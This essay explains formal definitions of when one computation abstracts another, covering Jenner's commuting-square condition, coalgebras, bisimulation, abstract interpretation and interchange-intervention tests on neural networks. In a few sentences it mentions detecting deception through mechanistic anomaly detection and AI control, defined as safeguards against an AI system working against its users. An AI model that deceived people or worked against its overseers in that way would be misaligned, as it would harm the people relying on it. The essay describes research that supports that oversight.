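# When one computation is an abstraction of another: formal definitions and how to check them

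## Jenner's question and the commuting-diagram definition

An abstraction of a computation is a simpler description of how the computation runs, one that leaves out detail but is still correct. For example, pseudocode can include the line "sort this list" without specifying the sorting method, and machine code describes what a processor does without mentioning logic gates. In these cases, engineers built the detailed system to match the abstract description, so there is little doubt that the two match. Training a neural network, by contrast, sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, but doesn't produce a description of the algorithm. Researchers propose a description afterwards, and then need to know what would make it true of the network.

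Erik Jenner's *Research agenda* (2023) puts this question at the centre of a plan for work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Jenner, then a PhD student at UC Berkeley, wrote that nobody can read an algorithm off a neural network's weights because people are bad at thinking in that format and the networks are often huge. Changing the format does not solve the problem of size. A neural network rewritten as a decision tree, for example, can still be too large to understand by looking at it. Understanding a system that large requires leaving out detail, and the hard part is choosing what to omit.

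The simplified version may help people understand the computation, but it has other uses. Tools that prove properties of programs have long worked on simplified models that no person reads. Another use is mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags inputs where a network reaches its output by a different mechanism than usual. The detector must distinguish mechanisms, but nobody has to understand them. Jenner therefore wanted a general theory of abstractions that would list all the abstractions of a given computation and identify those that suit a given purpose, such as detecting deception.

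### The consistency condition

In Jenner's framework, a computation has a set M of memory states, a step function f that takes each memory state to the next, a stopping test, a function that turns an input into a starting state, and a function that reads an output off the final state. A memory state is everything the computation holds at one moment. For a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, that means the tape and the register. The computation applies f to the starting state repeatedly until the stopping test succeeds. Every computation that always stops gives a function from inputs to outputs, and very different computations can give the same function.

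An abstraction map A is a function from M to some set M′ of abstract states. It may send several detailed states to one abstract state, and that is how detail gets lost. So far nothing ties A to the workings of the computation, since A could group the states by any property at all. The tie is the consistency condition: there has to be an abstract step f′, from M′ to M′, such that

A(f(m)) = f′(A(m)) for every memory state m.

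This can be drawn as a square in which both upper corners stand for M and both lower corners stand for M′. The arrow f runs along the top, f′ runs along the bottom, and A runs down each side. You can get from the upper left to the lower right by stepping and then abstracting, or by abstracting and then stepping. The diagram commutes if both routes always give the same result.

Whether a suitable f′ exists depends only on f and A. If A maps two states m and n to the same abstract state, f′ gets the same input for both and can return only one value, so A(f(m)) must equal A(f(n)). If this holds for every such pair, we can define f′ on an abstract state by taking any detailed state that A maps to it, applying f, and then applying A. The choice of detailed state doesn't affect the result. A partitions M into groups of states that it maps to the same abstract state, so we can check the condition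 by looking for two states in one group whose successors are in different groups.

Suppose a counter runs from 0 to 11 and then returns to 0. Let A map each number to its remainder on division by 3, and let the abstract step add 1, going from 2 back to 0. The abstraction could fail only where the counter wraps from 11 to 0. There the remainder goes from 2 to 0, which matches the abstract step, so the abstraction passes.

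Now let A map each number to "yes" if it is at least 6 and "no" otherwise. A maps both 4 and 5 to "no", but it maps their successors, 5 and 6, to "no" and "yes". A function f′ can't map "no" to both values, so the abstraction fails, even though "at least 6" is a clear property of the counter at every moment.

The remainder on division by 5 comes closer to passing. It fails only at state 11, whose remainder is 1 and should lead to 2, while the counter goes to 0. Someone who started the counter at 0 and watched eleven steps would see no failure. Of the 4,213,597 partitions of the twelve states, only six pass: the remainders on division by 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. The condition is strict, but meeting it doesn't guarantee a useful abstraction, since division by 1 keeps no information and division by 12 keeps all of it.

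### Four abstractions of a circuit

Jenner worked out most of the examples on circuits. A circuit is a set of nodes, wired without loops, in which each node computes a value from the values of its parents. It runs one node at a time, in a fixed order that puts parents before children. The memory state holds either a value or the label "undefined" for each node, and each step fills in one more value.

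A very crude abstraction treats the circuit as a black box. A takes a half-finished state, runs the rest of the circuit and returns the final output. Taking one more step first does not change this output, so f′ leaves the abstract state unchanged and the diagram commutes exactly. A can also keep less information, such as only whether the output contains an even number of ones.

A subcircuit abstraction keeps the values of some nodes and forgets the others. Much of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, takes this form. Jenner's example is the part of the language model GPT-2 small that identifies which name should complete a sentence as its indirect object. If a node inside the subcircuit has a parent outside it, f′ lacks an argument and needs a stand-in, such as zero or the parent's value on another input. Jenner thought values from other inputs were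 generally better. Whichever is used, the stand-in will sometimes be wrong, and the diagram then commutes only approximately.

One can also keep the whole circuit, divide it into modules, and treat each module as a single node. Jenner imagined a chess network that does tree search, with one module that proposes moves and another that evaluates positions. The division must not create loops between modules, so if node a feeds b and b feeds c, any module that contains a and c must also contain b. A maps a finished module to its output values and an unfinished one to "undefined". But the abstract state then doesn't show when a module is about to finish, and f′ requires that information. Jenner fixed this by adding the current position in the execution order to the abstract state, though he found the fix inelegant.

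The fourth, less standard example concerns circuits that compute the AND of a list of inputs, that is, whether all of them are 1. The gates can combine the inputs in pairs in a shallow tree or one after another in a long chain, and Jenner wanted an abstraction that covers all these arrangements. At each step, let A be the AND of all the values that no gate has used yet. An AND gate replaces two of these values with their AND, which leaves A's value unchanged, so f′ again does nothing. If there is a NOT gate anywhere in the tree, then on some inputs A's value flips when the run reaches that gate, and the condition fails.

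On a tree of AND gates, the AND of the waiting values always equals the final output, which is what the black-box map returns. The two maps are therefore the same function on that circuit's states, so the consistency condition cannot distinguish them. The description "a tree of AND gates" is more informative than "a black box with this output" only because A is computed by a simple rule that works for every tree of AND gates and breaks on other circuits, and the definition does not take that rule into account.

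### Exactness, timing and encoding

Jenner listed three limits of the framework. First, the condition is exact, while almost every abstraction that people use is slightly wrong somewhere. An approximate version would probably need a probability distribution over inputs, and an f′ that returns probabilities for the next abstract state. Second, the condition pairs each detailed step with one abstract step. A universal Turing machine, which simulates any other Turing machine from a description of it, spends many steps on each step of the machine it simulates. The simulated machine is a very natural abstraction of this process, but it doesn't meet the condition. Third, the framework doesn't address encoding. Describing a network as memory states and steps leaves out the question of which notation people can read. Jenner expected moderate extensions to deal with exactness and timing, but suspected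 that encoding might be a separate problem.

A commenter on the agenda thought this understated the problem with requiring exactness. The commenter argued that abstractions almost always leak, so the leaks should be the central subject, and that a safety result that needs exactly commuting diagrams has perhaps a 20% chance of being useful. Jenner agreed that practically every abstraction of a real network would leak, but argued that some hard problems, such as finding consistent abstractions efficiently, already arise in the exact case, and that their solutions would carry over to the leaky case.

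Whether they carry over depends a good deal on whether errors build up, a possibility Jenner raised himself. The counter suggests that errors can build up. Division by 5 goes wrong at only one state in twelve, but if the abstract counter runs on its own from 0, it is ahead by 2 after the first wrap and gives the wrong remainder at every state of the second round.

### Why internal structure should matter

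People who worry about an AI system are concerned with what it will do, meaning what outputs it will produce for given inputs. Jenner raised this as an objection to his own agenda. Suppose someone had a short Python program that was guaranteed to behave almost exactly like the network but used a completely different algorithm. The program would be enormously useful, even though it would not be an abstraction of the network's workings in any sense.

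Jenner hypothesized that the most tractable way to get a robust approximation of what a complicated computation does is to approximate its internal structure. If only a narrow range of inputs matters, one can train a smaller model to imitate the computation, but nothing ensures that the two will still agree on new kinds of input. Jenner acknowledged that he had little support for the hypothesis beyond intuition and some examples.

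Jenner also made a related conjecture that if two circuits have the same input-output behaviour and there is a short proof of this, the proof "factors through" a shared abstraction, meaning that it works essentially by showing that the circuits are built alike. A weaker form requires only that some proof of similar length works this way. Jenner thought that the hard part might be stating the conjecture precisely, and that any reasonable precise version might be false in general but often true for circuits found in practice.

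The nearest precise result is in Krajíček (2026), *Extended Frege proofs, circuits and rewriting*. Suppose two circuits C and D, made of AND, OR and NOT gates, have a k-step proof in a standard logical system that they always agree. Then a chain of O(k log k) moves leads from C to D, and the total size of the chain is polynomial in k and the sizes of C and D. Each move applies one law of Boolean algebra at one place in the circuit, once the circuit is written out as a formula. In the other direction, Kuperberg (2024), in *What is a bijective proof?*, had already proposed accepting a short chain of local moves between two circuits as a reasonable proof that they are equal.

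A short chain of rewrites between two circuits is not quite the same as shared structure. Compare the circuit "x" with the circuit "x OR (B AND NOT B)", where B can be arbitrarily large. Three rewrites turn the second into the first: B AND NOT B becomes 0, the two sides of the OR change places, and the 0 drops out. The circuits have almost no gates in common, but the proof still passes through an abstraction because it treats B as a box with an unknown value. Jenner had this sort of case in mind. It is less clear whether a long proof passes through an abstraction, because many small rewrites can replace every gate along the way. Krajíček's theorem bounds the length of the chain but does not supply an abstraction map that C and D share.

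Hardware engineers, who routinely check that two versions of a chip design agree, rely on the converse idea that similar circuits should have short proofs of equality. In *Equivalence Checking By Logic Relaxation*, Goldberg (2015) called a comprehensive definition of similarity "a tall order" and used a working one, in which two circuits are similar if, on the same input, the value of each wire in one is always determined by the values of a few wires in the other. This is close to an abstraction map from the states of one circuit to the states of the other, but it also requires each part of the result to depend on only a few parts of the original. Goldberg proved that if s wires are always enough at a given cut through the two circuits, then constraints on at most s + 1 wires each are enough to continue the equality proof past that cut, however complicated the circuits are. He offered as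 an intuition that the whole proof should then be short.

Jenner also saw a similarity to an idea of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for explanations of neural network behaviour that need not be readable by humans. ARC has since published an exact version of the idea in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). The paper starts from a remark by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it. It considers circuits made of reversible gates, with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. A random shuffle of all 30-bit strings would send around a thousand of these to strings that also end in ten zeros, and the chance that it sends none there is roughly e^(−1024). A circuit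 that flips every bit has this property because it turns the final zeros into ones.

ARC conjectured that there is a fast checking procedure that accepts every circuit with the property when given the right hint of polynomial length, but rejects 99% of random reversible circuits whatever the hint. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists expect to be false. Unless NP = coNP, some pairs of equal circuits also have no short Krajíček chain between them, so guaranteeing a short chain requires an assumption, such as the existence of a short proof.

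ARC's conjecture does not settle Jenner's. Jenner conjectured that if there is a short proof about two circuits, they share structure. ARC conjectured that if a surprising fact holds for one circuit, a short hint exists, but conceded that the hint might not describe anything one would naturally call structure. The copy of *A computational no-coincidence principle* on the forum LessWrong dates the conjecture to 2023 and says ARC had not worked on it directly for a while. A follow-up, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proved that under one plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones. Neither post proves the conjecture.

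### What became of the agenda

Jenner posted the agenda on 2 February 2023, after a more technical post on 14 January about abstractions as maps between coalgebras. In June 2023 he, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Egor Zverev published a comparison of methods for testing claims about a network's internal workings. The work then turned to anomaly detection and experiments. Two posts on mechanistic anomaly detection followed on 3 April 2024, one of them a list of empirical projects. A post on 4 June 2024 presented evidence that a chess-playing network looks ahead at future moves.

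In January 2025 Jenner listed his research mistakes from the previous two years. The first was being too attached to the idea of using abstractions of computation for anomaly detection. He still thought there could be something in it, but he had "wasted a lot of time on it" and should have worried more when it failed to beat simple baselines. He also regretted doing purely theoretical work without collaborators or good mentorship when he had only about two and a half years of research experience, and judged that it had not been a good use of time in expectation. These regrets concern the detection method and the way he worked, and a definition of abstraction can be sound even if nobody has yet built a good detector on it. The following month he joined Google DeepMind. He concentrates there on AI control, according to *Erik Jenner*, a profile by the mentoring programme MATS. AI control is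 the study of safeguards that hold even if an AI system works against its users.

Other work on anomaly detection has not produced a definition either. In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reported that nobody had turned the hope for anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that ARC had mostly deprioritized it. It also said that ARC uses "mechanistic" without a clear definition.

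While still working on anomaly detection, Jenner remarked that it might be hard to get the right notion of a "good explanation" from an AI system, but that once people had such a notion, AI could safely search for explanations that fit it. ARC's later work is relevant to both points. ARC studies "mechanistic" estimators, which predict a computation's average output from its structure rather than from a sample of runs. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to replace the word "mechanistic" with a formal property. The group conjectured that some such estimator always does strictly better than random sampling, by a specific measure of accumulated error. If this had been true, researchers might have found mechanistic estimators by searching for anything with the formal property, a task well suited to AI systems.

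After ARC had spent about a person-year on the conjecture, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a close variant, and ARC verified it in the proof-checking language Lean. The counterexample makes the main conjecture very likely false. The property was already a doubtful stand-in for being mechanistic, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which sample at evenly spread points, often have it and are not mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues now say it was a strategic mistake to put so much effort into a formal problem that AI could predictably have solved for them, and ARC has moved effort to conceptual work.

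## Fitting the definition to different kinds of system

The consistency condition, A(f(m)) = f′(A(m)), assumes that each memory state leads to exactly one next state. But a program with several threads can have many possible next states, a language model usually picks its next word at random, and a robot's next state depends on the action it takes. The condition needs a different form for each of these systems.

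Jenner ran into the problem with ordinary addition, which takes two numbers and returns one. In *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras*, the January 2023 post that preceded his agenda, he took A to be the map that rounds a real number to 11 decimal digits. The right-hand arrow of the square is A, applied to the sum. The left-hand arrow starts from a pair of numbers, which A doesn't accept. The obvious fix is to round each number separately, but Jenner wanted the general rule that determines one downward arrow from the other.

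With rounding, this square commutes only approximately. Rounding 0.4 and 0.4 to whole numbers and then adding gives 0, but adding first gives 0.8, which rounds to 1. An exact example is the map A that takes a whole number to its last digit, because the last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their sum.

### Algebras and coalgebras

Jenner took the rule from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. An endofunctor F on sets turns every set X into a set F(X), and every function A from X to Y into a function F(A) from F(X) to F(Y). Applying F to the function that does A and then B must give the function that does F(A) and then F(B). F must also turn the identity function on X, which returns its input unchanged, into the identity function on F(X). For addition, F(X) is the set of pairs of elements of X, and F(A) applies A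 to both members of a pair.

An algebra of F is a function from F(M) to M, and a coalgebra of F is a function from M to F(M). Fairbanks (2025), in *Set-sets*, explains that algebra is about operations with many inputs and one output, like addition, while coalgebra is about "co-operations" with one input and many outputs. Running systems are usually coalgebras. Jacobs (2012), in *Introduction to Coalgebra*, describes a coalgebra as a set of states and their dynamics, with F determining the kind of dynamics.

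A morphism is a map A that makes the square commute when F(A) is the arrow on the side where F(M) stands:

- for algebras, A(f(u)) = f′(F(A)(u)) for every u in F(M);
- for coalgebras, F(A)(f(m)) = f′(A(m)) for every m in M.

This solves the addition puzzle, because F and A together determine the other downward arrow. The check from the deterministic case also works for coalgebras. A suitable f′ exists exactly when F(A)(f(m)) = F(A)(f(n)) for all states m and n that A maps to the same abstract state.

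| Kind of system | F(M) | What F(A) does | What each group of states must determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic step | M itself | applies A | the next group |
| Binary operation | pairs of elements | applies A to both | the group of the result, given two groups |
| Several possible next states | sets of states | applies A to every member | which groups can come next |
| Random step | probability distributions over states | adds up the chances within each group | the chance of each next group |
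| Labelled actions | sets of (action, next state) pairs | applies A to the state and keeps the action | which groups each action can lead to |

Jenner also treated an image classifier as a coalgebra, so the step doesn't have to be a step in time. In this case F(M) is the same set of labels for every M, and the condition requires the abstraction of an image to keep enough information to predict the image's label.

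### Branching, chance and actions

For a system with several possible next states, *Universal coalgebra* (Rutten, 2000) shows that the commuting square amounts to two requirements. If m can step to n, then A(m) must be able to step to A(n). And if A(m) can step to an abstract state b, then m must be able to step to some detailed state that A maps to b.

When steps are random, we also have to compare their probabilities. Suppose a system has states a, b and c. From a, the chances of moving to a, b and c are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. From b, they are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Let A merge a and b into one abstract state. The chance of staying in the merged state is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 from a and 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 from b. Both reach c with chance 0.5, so the abstract step is well defined. It doesn't matter that a and b divide their chances differently within the merged state. The chances from c can be anything, because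 c isn't merged with another state.

If b's chance of moving to c is lowered to 0.4 and its chance of moving to a is raised to 0.5, a and b can't be merged, because no single f′ can give the merged state a 0.5 chance of reaching c when the system is in a and a 0.4 chance when it is in b. But if we record only which states are possible next, a and b can still be merged, since each can lead to all three states. Whether A is an abstraction of this system therefore depends on the choice of F, so anyone who claims that it is has to state that choice.

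With labelled actions, the condition must hold for each action separately. For the twelve-state counter with A as the remainder on division by 3, A passes if the available actions are "add 1" and "double", both wrapping round at 12. It fails if "halve and round down" is also available, because the states 2 and 5 have the same remainder, but halving takes them to 1 and 2, which have different remainders. In causal models, interventions take the place of actions.

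Jenner pointed out that this isn't a complete definition of a good abstraction for an agent, because it ignores the agent's goals. Two states could respond identically to every action even though one is much more desirable. A partial remedy is to use a machine from Rutten's catalogue of systems that produces an output in each state. If the output is the agent's reward, F(A) leaves it unchanged, so A can merge only states with equal rewards.

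### Bisimulation and simulation

Computer scientists were comparing programs in this way long before Jenner. *where simulation came from* (2025) reproduces a handwritten memo from 1970 in which Robin Milner, a pioneer of program verification, observed that programmers often store data in an unnatural form for efficiency but keep thinking in the natural one. His example program replaces every occurrence of a character in one array with the contents of another array. To verify it, he compared it with an unwritten ideal program that works on strings. He hoped for "a kind of homomorphism" from the real program's states to the ideal program's states. If the real program simulates the ideal one, a proof that the ideal program is correct also covers the real one. Someone studying a neural network has to guess the ideal program, which Milner's programmers already had in mind.

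In *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, Milner (1971) treated two programs as equivalent if each simulates the other. This equivalence ignores differences in how programs control the order of operations and represent data, and he regarded each class of equivalent programs as an approximation to an algorithm. The computer scientist Davide Sangiorgi, quoted in *where simulation came from*, thinks Milner's most important contribution may have been the proof technique of listing the pairs of related states and checking each pair by looking one step ahead.

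Mutual simulation is too weak for branching systems. For example, one vending machine might always offer both tea and coffee after a customer inserts a coin, while a second sometimes offers both and sometimes enters a state that offers only tea. The first machine can match every move of the second, and the second can match every move of the first by never entering the tea-only state. Each machine therefore simulates the other, even though a customer at the second may be unable to get coffee.

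David Park's 1981 notion of bisimulation distinguishes the two machines. A bisimulation is a relation between the states of two systems such that, whenever two states are related and either one takes a step, the other can take a matching step, and the resulting states are also related. When the second machine moves to its tea-only state, the first must move to the state that offers both drinks. The first machine can then serve coffee, but the second can't match that step.

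Rutten gave a definition of bisimulation that works for any endofunctor. A set R of pairs of states, one from each system, is a bisimulation if we can give R its own step function so that taking the first member of each pair is a morphism to one system and taking the second member is a morphism to the other. He proved that a function A is a morphism exactly when the set of pairs (m, A(m)) is a bisimulation. To show that a morphism gives a bisimulation, we let each pair take the steps that m takes and use A to fill in the second member. So every abstraction that satisfies the condition is a bisimulation between the detailed and the abstract system, in which each detailed state has exactly one partner.

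A bisimulation can relate a state to many others, so it can also compare two detailed systems when neither is a simplification of the other. Suppose two deterministic computations, with steps f₁ and f₂, have abstraction maps A₁ and A₂ to the same abstract computation, with step f′. We can relate a state m of the first to a state n of the second whenever A₁(m) = A₂(n). Then A₁(f₁(m)) = f′(A₁(m)) = f′(A₂(n)) = A₂(f₂(n)), so their successors are related too.

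One-sided simulation requires only that the abstract system match every detailed step, so the abstract system may have extra steps of its own. Any map A gives such an abstraction if we add an abstract step from A(m) to A(n) for every detailed step from m to n. The map that records whether the counter is at least 6 failed the consistency condition, but it works here because "no" may lead to either "no" or "yes". If the abstract system can never reach a bad state, neither can the detailed one. But if the abstract system has a run that reaches a bad state, the detailed system may have no corresponding run.

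### Abstract interpretation

*Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) builds a general theory of program analysis on this one-sided idea. The theory works with sets of states because an analyst usually wants to know what holds for all inputs. The abstraction map A takes a set of detailed states to an abstract value, and a concretisation map γ takes an abstract value back to the set of all detailed states it describes. For abstract values, a ≤ b means that a is at least as precise as b. The two maps must satisfy the condition that A(X) ≤ a exactly when γ(a) contains every member of X. This makes A(X) the most precise abstract value that describes every state in X.

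Take the integers, with "negative", "zero", "positive" and "unknown" as the abstract values, plus one for the empty set. Then A({3, 8}) is "positive", A({−2, 5}) is "unknown", and γ("positive") is the set of all positive integers. An abstract step f′ is sound if

A(f(X)) ≤ f′(A(X)) for every set X.

A sound abstraction may lose precision but never excludes anything that can happen. It is complete if the two sides of the soundness condition are equal, which is the consistency condition applied to sets.

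Multiplication is complete for signs, since the signs of two numbers determine the sign of their product. Addition is sound but not complete. *Incompleteness of States w.r.t. Traces in Model Checking* illustrates this with −1 + 1. The sum is 0, so its abstraction is "zero", but the abstract calculation uses only "negative" and "positive", so it must return "unknown". A different f′ can't fix this, because the same two signs also cover −1 + 5 and −5 + 1. Completeness depends only on the operation and the choice of abstract values.

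Soundness is easy to get wrong, even for signs. Suppose we count 0 as positive and keep the usual rule that positive times negative is negative. Then the rule makes 0 × −1 negative, but the product is 0, which we counted as positive. Cousot uses this case in *A Formal Introduction to Abstract Interpretation* to show why zero needs its own sign. Cousot (2024) recalled finding an error in a rule of signs that Michel Sintzoff had published, and gave it as one reason the field needed proofs of correctness.

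Completeness is much harder to get than soundness, and no general procedure can recognise it. In *Elusive but Coverable*, Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026) fixed an abstraction and a non-empty set of inputs, and studied the class of programs for which the abstraction loses no precision on those inputs. Unless the abstraction is trivial, meaning that it keeps all information or none, no algorithm can list exactly the programs in this class. Under mild assumptions, none can list exactly the programs outside it either. However, an algorithm can list a subset of the class that includes, for every program in the class, one that computes the same function. The theorem concerns programs that can use unlimited memory. A neural network with finite-precision numbers and a bounded input has finitely many states, so one could in principle check them all, but in practice there are far too many.

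### Abstracting states or sets of states

A commenter used abstract interpretation to argue that Jenner's notion of abstraction was too narrow. In a partition, each state has exactly one abstract value, but the commenter thought many purposes call for overlapping sets, so that one state has several abstract values at different levels of precision. In abstract interpretation, two abstract values can even describe the same set of detailed states.

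Jenner replied that the disagreement might be mostly about what to count as one abstraction. The collection of all partitions of a computation includes finer and coarser ones, so it also offers several levels of precision. He still thought partitions were right for his own agenda, because he wanted to throw away low-level detail and the commenter's structures seemed to add some. He had not yet studied abstract interpretation.

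The reply works for a few overlapping sets, because one can cut them into smaller pieces that don't overlap. It doesn't work for intervals, a standard choice in program analysis. To recover every interval from a single partition of the integers, we would have to put each integer in its own group, which would discard no information. An interval analysis can lose information about a set of several integers, but not about a single integer. It describes {1, 9} as "between 1 and 9", but describes {7} exactly. Because Jenner's map abstracts single states, a partition suits a claim about how a network handles each input. Overlapping values suit a guarantee that covers many inputs together, since an interval analysis abstracts sets of states.

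Ranzato and Tapparo made the relation between the two exact in *Generalizing the Paige-Tarjan Algorithm by Abstract Interpretation*. They treated a partition as a special case of a set of abstract values. A partition is a bisimulation exactly when its abstract values are complete for three operations on sets of states: intersection, complement, and finding all states that can step into a given set. Dropping complement gives the equivalence in which two states simulate each other. This supports the commenter, because that equivalence is a standard way of comparing states, and they handled it with abstract values that need not come from a partition.

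### Many detailed steps for one abstract step

All of these diagrams still pair one detailed step with one abstract step. The condition fails for a clock that ticks every second if A keeps only the minutes. The minute changes only on every sixtieth tick, so two states with the same minute can have successors with different minutes.

A reader of *Research agenda* proposed relaxing the condition. Whenever m has a next step, the abstract system must step from A(m) to A(n) for some later state n, any number of steps after m. The clock now passes, since every state in minute 5 eventually leads to minute 6. But an abstract clock whose minute hand runs backwards also passes, because every state in minute 5 leads to minute 4 if we wait most of an hour. In a system that keeps returning to all of its states, the relaxed condition accepts any abstract step.

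Jenner worried about the states in between, because A would presumably have to map all of them to A(m), and it might be impossible to recover A(m) from the memory in the middle of an update. The reader then suggested leaving A undefined on some states, provided that each leads to a state where A is defined.

Jenner's own idea was to let the abstraction specify which moments count as high-level steps, and to apply A only then. To express this with the original condition, we mark some states and define one long step as running f from a marked state until it reaches the next one. We then require A and f′ to be consistent with the long step. For the clock, we mark the states in which the seconds are at zero, and the backwards minute hand fails the condition. For a universal Turing machine, we can mark the states in which it has just finished simulating one step of the other machine.

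Jenner thought this would be flexible enough to "support everything", and that the practical difficulty would be searching efficiently for good high-level steps, even in circuits. But the flexibility also lets us mark only the first and last states of each run. The whole computation then becomes a single step, and the condition compares only inputs and outputs. A claim that uses marked states should therefore include the rule for marking them, and that rule should be chosen before the test.

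Older work on bisimulation offers stricter options. Weak bisimulation treats some moves as silent, meaning an observer can't see them. One system may match a visible move of the other by making the same move with any number of silent moves before and after it. This suits a program that does internal bookkeeping between visible actions, but someone has to decide which moves are silent.

Stuttering bisimulation is defined on states instead of moves. If some state in a group can step into a different group, every state in the first group must be able to reach that other group by a path that stays in the first group until the final step. The clock passes with its minute hand running forwards, but the backwards version fails because the path from minute 5 to minute 4 goes through every other minute. Ranzato and Tapparo showed that their scheme also covers a "divergence-blind" version of stuttering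 bisimulation, which ignores whether a system can stay in one group forever. But the states between two abstract steps still need abstract values, so stuttering bisimulation does not remove Jenner's worry about half-finished updates.

### Jenner's doubts about the formalism

Jenner saw no strong reason in advance why algebras and coalgebras should be the right formalism. He pursued it because it fitted abstractions he already had in mind, and because new choices of F often led to sensible new ones. He found it annoying to prove things twice, once for algebras and once for coalgebras. A more general construction covers both, but he wasn't sure that going further into abstract theory was advisable. All of his examples were about ordinary sets, so he also wondered whether category theory was needed. He largely accepted that partitions would be a better basic object than maps, because two maps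 that differ only in how they name the abstract states count as different morphisms, although they contain the same information. A commenter doubted that the diagrams lead to anything one can act on.

Jenner considered none of the technical complaints decisive, but he worried more that the whole approach might be trivial or misguided, and one of his own examples partly supports this worry. A general-purpose optimizer takes a loss function, which scores every element of M, and returns an element of M. We can turn any loss function on abstract states into one on detailed states by applying A and then scoring the result, so one arrow of the square points upwards. Jenner took the diagram to require that A keep enough information to select the right abstract output for every loss function. But we can define f′ as converting the abstract loss function into a detailed one, running the detailed optimizer,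 and applying A to its answer. The square then commutes for every A. It tests something only if f′ is fixed beforehand, as when a programmer asks whether gradient descent with a computer's limited-precision numbers matches gradient descent on real numbers.

Jenner thought that such meaningless cases would be less of a problem than a good abstraction that the formalism can't express, which he said "would be a pretty big deal". The universal Turing machine is almost an example, because it fits the formalism only with long steps, and the formalism doesn't specify which states to mark.

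## Testing whether a neural network carries out a given algorithm

A network that runs once from input to output is a circuit in Jenner's sense. Its wiring fixes the steps, so nobody has to decide which states to mark. But claims about networks are usually about their parts, for example that a certain group of neurons holds the result of a comparison and that later neurons use this result. We can't establish that later neurons use the result by watching the network run, because the group could hold it even if nothing later depended on it. We have to change what the group holds and see what happens to the output.

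### Networks as causal models

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that calculates its value from other variables. An intervention replaces some of these mechanisms with fixed values and lets the rest run. A neural network has this form. Its variables are its activations (the numbers its neurons produce), and its mechanisms are the calculations that turn one layer's activations into the next layer's. We intervene by overwriting an activation during a run. We can read and set every variable in a network exactly, which is rarely possible for researchers who model the weather or an economy.

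Suppose an intervention i sets some of the network's activations. Let Run(i) be the values of all activations afterwards, and let Run′ be the same thing for the proposed algorithm. The abstraction map A turns activations into values of the algorithm's variables. It also turns i into an intervention A(i) on the algorithm, which sets the corresponding variables to the corresponding values. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

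A(Run(i)) = Run′(A(i)) for every intervention i that A can translate.

Intervening and then abstracting must give the same result as abstracting and then intervening. Jenner pointed out in *Research agenda* that this is his commuting square with interventions as the horizontal arrows. Choosing an input counts as an intervention, so the condition covers ordinary runs too.

The definition goes back to Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), who asked when two causal models describe the same system consistently. Beckers and Halpern (2019) added stricter versions. In the strictest version, called constructive abstraction, each abstract variable has its own cluster of detailed variables, and the clusters don't overlap. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the definition for neural networks.

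In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, 99 people vote on a petition after seeing advertisements. The abstract model keeps only the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33 and whether the petition passes. If we make 20 people in one group vote yes and the other 13 vote no, it doesn't matter which 20 we choose, so the group's total can replace its 33 individual votes. If one voter's choice influenced people in another group, which 20 we chose would matter, and the abstraction would fail.

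Geiger and colleagues proved that any such clustering can be built from three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values of a variable. Jenner's subcircuits come from dropping variables, and his modules come from merging variables.

### Interchange interventions

To write down A for a real network, we would have to specify which patterns of activation stand for "True" and which for "False". An interchange intervention avoids this by taking activation values from another run of the network.

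The standard example is the hierarchical equality task, which takes four objects and asks whether (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4). The answer is True if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. The obvious algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the two results. Suppose we think that a particular group of neurons holds the result of the first comparison. We test this as follows:

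1. Run the network on a base input, 3, 3, 5, 7. The first pair is equal and the second isn't, so the answer is False.
2. Run it on a source input, 1, 2, 4, 4, and record the activations of the chosen neurons. In this run the first comparison gives False.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the chosen neurons with the recorded activations.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. Its first comparison is now False and its second is still False, so its output is True.

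If the claim is right, the network must now output True, although the correct answer for 3, 3, 5, 7 is False. A network that stored the result of the comparison elsewhere would still output False.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For this task with three possible objects, Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand, with two hidden layers of eight neurons each. Four neurons in the first hidden layer represent the first comparison, and the other four represent the second. The 81 inputs give 6,561 pairs of base and source, and 531,441 triples of a base and two sources, one for each comparison. The algorithm matched the network on all of them.

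Networks that learn from data rarely store each variable in its own neuron. A variable may be spread over many neurons, each of which also carries part of something else. For example, suppose a network stores two bits as the coordinates of a point, but rotates the axes by 20 degrees. Each neuron then holds a mixture of both bits, and swapping one neuron doesn't swap either bit cleanly. We can fix this with an alignment map, an invertible re-description of the activations. Here we rotate the axes back, swap one coordinate, and reapply the 20-degree rotation. Distributed alignment search learns a suitable rotation by training it until swaps have the same effects as in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues report that this recovers the two comparisons in a network trained on hierarchical equality, although they aren't apparent from its weights. A claim that a network carries out an algorithm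 must specify which alignment maps are allowed, because with no restrictions one can match any algorithm to any network.

An IIA score also needs a baseline. Suppose the network solves the task perfectly, but the chosen neurons have no effect on its output. With three equally likely objects, the first comparison has the same result in base and source 5/9 of the time. In those cases, the intervention changes neither the algorithm's output nor the network's, so a completely wrong claim scores 56%.

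Even a score of 100% doesn't prove that the neurons hold the result of comparing x1 and x2. If they held copies of x1 and x2 instead, the swap would have the same effect, because later layers would compare the swapped copies. The test establishes that the chosen neurons affect the output only through whether x1 equals x2, but not that the network has already made the comparison by that point.

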